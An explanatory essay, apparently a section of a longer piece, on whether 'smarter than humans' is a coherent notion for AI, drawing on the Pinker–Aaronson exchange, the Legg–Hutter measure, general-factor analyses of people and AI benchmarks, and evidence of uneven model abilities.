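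Aaronson replied that this was a big departure from what Pinker had seemed to be saying. Aaronson uses "coherent" to mean roughly that we could recognize the thing if we saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent by that standard but impossible, while a square circle isn't even coherent. His example of something we could recognize is a mind that surpasses von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

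In his clarification, Pinker drops the claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning and instead makes a claim about what can exist, which needs different evidence. Physics rules out flying by willpower, but nobody has found a comparable law that limits minds to the human level. Aaronson points out that evolution never selected human brains for skill at subjects like algebraic number theory. Pinker also concedes a lot with the Superman comparison, because machines that each have one superpower can together do most of what Superman does.

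### A formal measure and its hidden weights

Pinker had complained in the first exchange that "no logician has ever outlined a normative model" of general intelligence, meaning a precise account of what ideal performance would be. In fact, the AI researchers Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had published one in 2007. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

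where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight. The rewards supply the goals. Two environments that work the same way but reward opposite behavior count separately, so Legg and Hutter's measure meets Pinker's demand that any definition of intelligence specify a goal and an environment.

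In another reply to Pinker on Aaronson's blog, John Lawrence Aspden pointed to AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent of this kind. As Aspden acknowledges, no computer could run AIXI, and the theory doesn't treat the agent as part of the world it acts in. But AIXI is a definition of ideal performance, which Pinker said didn't exist.

The formula gives every agent one number, but the scale depends on the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine chosen to run the programs, because the shortest program for an environment can be longer on one machine than on another. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X earns 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.4 and 0.9. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the first environment is 3 bits long and the shortest for the second is 6. X then scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.103, and Y scores about 0.064.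 On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, X scores about 0.038 and Y about 0.119, so the ranking reverses.

Switching between two machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which limits how much the choice can matter. But a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and the fixed number can be much larger than 10. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if we constrain the choice of reference machine, and proved a no-free-lunch result for a version with finite environments.

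The weighting problem therefore remains, because the choice of reference machine sets the weights. But if one agent dominates another, meaning it earns more in every environment, it scores higher on every reference machine, because all the weights are positive. No agent can dominate all others across every computable environment, since for any agent we can invent an environment that punishes whatever it does. The mathematics doesn't rule out an AI that dominates humans across the much smaller set of tasks people care about.

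### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale but keep the idea of general intelligence. Their definition is very close to Pinker's definition of intelligence but adds breadth. A system has more general intelligence if it can reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. So general intelligence comes in degrees, but along many dimensions. People have a lot of it, but they are helpless in the deep sea or interstellar space and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

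Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who distinguishes superintelligence from "savant" systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below us in others. They call the likely result *strange intelligence*, in contrast to *familiar intelligence*, which has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses we are used to. A strange intelligence might show superhuman insight and then, within the same subject, make a mistake that few people would make. System B is a simple case, though a real system could have thousands of strengths and weaknesses.

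This affects how we should test AI systems. Researchers often look for simple questions that a model gets wrong, and such failures in GPT-3 started the exchange between Pinker and Aaronson. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even the most capable strange intelligence will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so a few silly errors don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about other tasks from a brilliant result on one kind, so we have to test a system on many different tasks to learn how broad its abilities are.

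Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no formula can rank all minds, but they still say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This is a sound way to compare minds without a single scale. If a machine outperformed people by almost any plausible metric of general intelligence, we could likewise call it smarter than us without first choosing the right metric. They doubt that AI systems will develop this way, but their case against a single scale doesn't establish that prediction.

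## Whether abilities rise together: people, animals and AI systems

The word "smarter" is more useful if a mind that beats another at one task usually beats it at other tasks too. Only measurement can show whether this is so, and researchers have measured it in people, animals and, more recently, AI systems.

### Intelligence as a word like "strength"

Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion is coherent even if intelligence is not a pure essence. In his view, intelligence is a fuzzy but useful concept, like physical strength, and comparisons among people and among animals show that it is useful. He also points out that AI systems that rely on scaling up general methods have beaten systems that engineers assembled from specialized parts.

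Alexander compares intelligence to strength to explain what he means by "fuzzy". The boxer Mike Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger in a fight, while Schwarzenegger might lift more weight, so there may be no fact about which of them is stronger. But Tyson is certainly stronger than Alexander's grandmother. Likewise, we can't say whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, but he was smarter than a toddler. "Strength" would be worthless as a summary if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. Alexander would give up the concept of intelligence if mental abilities were similarly unrelated to each other and no use in practice.

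Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, suggests that intelligence might be more like funniness than strength. People roughly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but if the funniest joke you know scores 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. He finds it "very questionable" that intelligence is an unbounded quantity that means the same thing for every organism and machine. Alexander's argument needs only the weaker claim that abilities tend to improve together and can go some way beyond ours.

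### People and animals

Alexander's evidence about people includes the SAT, an American university entrance test, whose math and verbal scores correlate at 0.72. If the scores follow bell curves and we pick two test-takers at random, the one with the better math score will also have the better verbal score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Alexander allows that tutoring, childhood diet or a knack for taking tests may explain part of the link. The two sections are also similar, since both are written tests that depend on reading.

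Wider sets of tests show the same tendency. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have also found that g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. This partly answers the worry about how to weight different abilities. In practice, two psychologists who choose different tests rank people in nearly the same order, though in principle their rankings could differ greatly.

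Krakauer cites a 2003 study that found evidence of a g factor in mice. The study compared mice with one another, not with other species, so it doesn't contradict Kelly's claim that no single line ranks all species.

Abilities can rise together within each species without rising together across species. Suppose that within each of two bird species, the birds that best remember places are also the best at learning from other birds. One species hides food and has an excellent memory for places but learns little from other birds. The other lives in flocks and learns a lot from other birds but has a poor memory for places. Each species has its own g factor, but neither is better than the other at both abilities.

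Kelly may therefore be right that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Animals with such different bodies are also hard to give the same test. But he chose animals that are all good at something, and some comparisons can be clear even if a complete ranking is impossible. Just as Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, a gorilla can solve many more kinds of problem than a clam.

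### The football quotient

Even if abilities rise together in people, they might not do so in machines. One reply to Alexander's post makes this point with an imaginary "football quotient", which combines a written test on football with a physical one. People's scores on the two tests would probably correlate, since those who play the game also learn its rules. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would probably have done very well on the written test and been unable to take the physical one, while a trained monkey could have taken only the physical one.

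The reply's explanation is that nearly all people share the same basic design. They can see, remember, use language and control their bodies, while an AI system may lack one of these abilities altogether. For example, GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, but it had no long-term memory, so it couldn't have represented a client over several meetings. On this view, the question of whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car has no good answer.

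This is a good reason not to apply human correlations to machines. But a shared design can't fully explain g, because what everyone has in common doesn't explain why people differ. Something that affects many abilities at once must also vary between people. One commenter suggested that this could be the quality of a person's neurons, which are of much the same type throughout the brain. The commenter pointed out that g correlates even with reaction speed, and thought computing power might play a similar role in AI systems. The commenter also argued that the case for an intelligence explosion is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities, since a system could still improve the whole bundle.

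### What the bitter lesson adds

The idea that computing power improves many abilities at once comes from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton gives the example of chess, where many researchers had hoped to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

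Search and learning are general methods, but they can produce very narrow systems, such as that chess computer or AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. So the early examples of the bitter lesson are compatible with Kelly's view that AI will consist of many specialists.

Language models are better evidence for Alexander, because both the training method and the resulting system are general. Developers train them to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kearns (2026) describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* how researchers realised they could present translation, summarising and many other tasks as text to continue, and that larger models did better at all of them. The research group Epoch AI recalls in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that these models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

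In Popular Science, Pinker also attributed AI's progress in the 2010s to "the brute-force power of faster chips and bigger data" rather than to a better understanding of intelligence. He offered this as a reason to expect less from AI, but if the bitter lesson is right, it supports the opposite conclusion, because engineers can add chips and data without first working out how each mental gadget works.

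Alexander's last step is that if AI research is one of the abilities that improve, better systems can help build even better ones. This makes an intelligence explosion coherent, but doesn't show that one will happen. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, which would slow progress even as the researchers became more capable.

### Correlations among AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, as the tests. Krakauer analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Both figures are higher than the usual range for people.

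The result depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Epoch AI used a more varied collection, which included video, computer games and operating a desktop computer, the first component captured only about half of the variance in scores. Many models had no score on some of these benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

The main difficulty with all these figures is that newer models tend to be better at everything. As Epoch AI points out elsewhere, models released years apart differ on almost any task, and this raises the correlations. Suppose old models score either 20 or 40 on each of two tests, and new models score either 70 or 90. Within each generation, all four combinations of scores are equally common, so the scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. But if we combine equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation is 0.86.

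Model size has a similar effect. Kearns studied 19 reasoning and language tasks on a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. This factor partly reflected how large the models were, and after Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns also built a model that accounts for size and lets scores level off as they approach the maximum. This model produced two large factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version that let scores level off without accounting for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor may be due more to the assumption that scores rise in a straight line than to size.

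*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines the most recent models, using a July 2026 leaderboard with complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and a model's release date predicted about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting for release date cut the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

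Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, such as using software tools to complete a task, measure something separate. They did not form their own factor by the rule chosen in advance. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in its results on these four, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the methods that predicted best, but worse with another family of methods. So there is probably more than one dimension, but a single number accounts for most of the differences between models.

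Krakauer thinks the general factor may have started to break up. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to build models specialized for reasoning. But the second figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could change it a lot. With four models, the first component also has to account for at least a third of the variance, even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Zhu's much larger sample of later models still has a dominant factor.

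Progress over time makes it harder to tell whether AI models have one underlying ability, so analysts are right to adjust for it. But that progress is relevant to whether later systems can be smarter than earlier ones. In the invented example above, the models have no general ability and their strengths are unrelated within each generation, yet every new model beats every old model on both tests.

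### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why AI models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

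A second, weaker component in Epoch AI's data slightly supports the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. An Epoch AI researcher named it "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the resulting skill apparently didn't carry over fully to mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence.

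The contingent world is close to Pinker's picture of separate gadgets. Progress would probably be more expensive there, since skill at one task would help little with others. But a company with enough money and data could still put a very large number of gadgets into one system. Epoch AI expects abilities of all kinds to keep improving in that world for as long as developers can afford it.

### How Pinker's and Kelly's claims have held up

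In Popular Science, Pinker called each AI system of 2018 an "idiot savant" that could do very little outside the tasks its designers had prepared it for. That description fit the game-playing and photo-captioning programs he had in mind, but it no longer fits the leading models. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *'Mixed feelings'* (AFP, 2026) reports that an engineer used the same model, rather than one built for ciphers, to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

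Pinker also wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, but DeepMind and OpenAI were already pursuing one at the time.

Kelly's record is more mixed. His rule that a general unit can't outperform specialized ones failed for language, where general models replaced many specialized programs, but it may still hold elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that some prominent models remain specialized, such as Cursor's Tab and OpenAI's Codex series, which are both built for programming. But these are variations on the same general technology, and most leading models are at least meant to do everything.

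Kelly also wrote in The Technium that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". He meant that he could find no measure of AI's performance, as opposed to the resources going into it, that doubled at regular intervals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, now has such a measure, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by a model half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

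This answers Kelly's challenge as he worded it, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself is growing exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units we can trust. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Task length at least has a natural unit, but we can't assume that a 20-hour task takes twice as much ability as a 10-hour one. If we count each doubling of task length as one step of ability, the same data show linear growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had told Kelly something similar, that AI improves one level at a time while each level takes exponentially more effort to reach.

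### Uneven ability

Kelly's prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" has held up so far. Correlations between benchmarks can't refute it, because they compare models with each other and don't measure whether any one model is equally good at everything. If every model scored 50 points lower on vision than on mathematics, the correlation between the two tests could be perfect even though every model was lopsided. For the same reason, finding a general factor among AI models doesn't mean that people can be ranked on the same scale. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse has been true of many models.

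*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026; not Kevin Kelly), by Google researchers, tests for this kind of weakness with 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly different version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Because the researchers started from known failures, the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but it does show that models which are excellent at advanced mathematics can still be unreliable at things most people do without effort.

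Ability can also be uneven within one job. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without help, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Both tasks are part of an AI lab's work, and someone who judged the agents by the first result alone would have badly overestimated the second.

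OpenAI estimates that the same agents doubled their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A system that kept improving like this could eventually surpass people at everything, even if its abilities stayed just as uneven.
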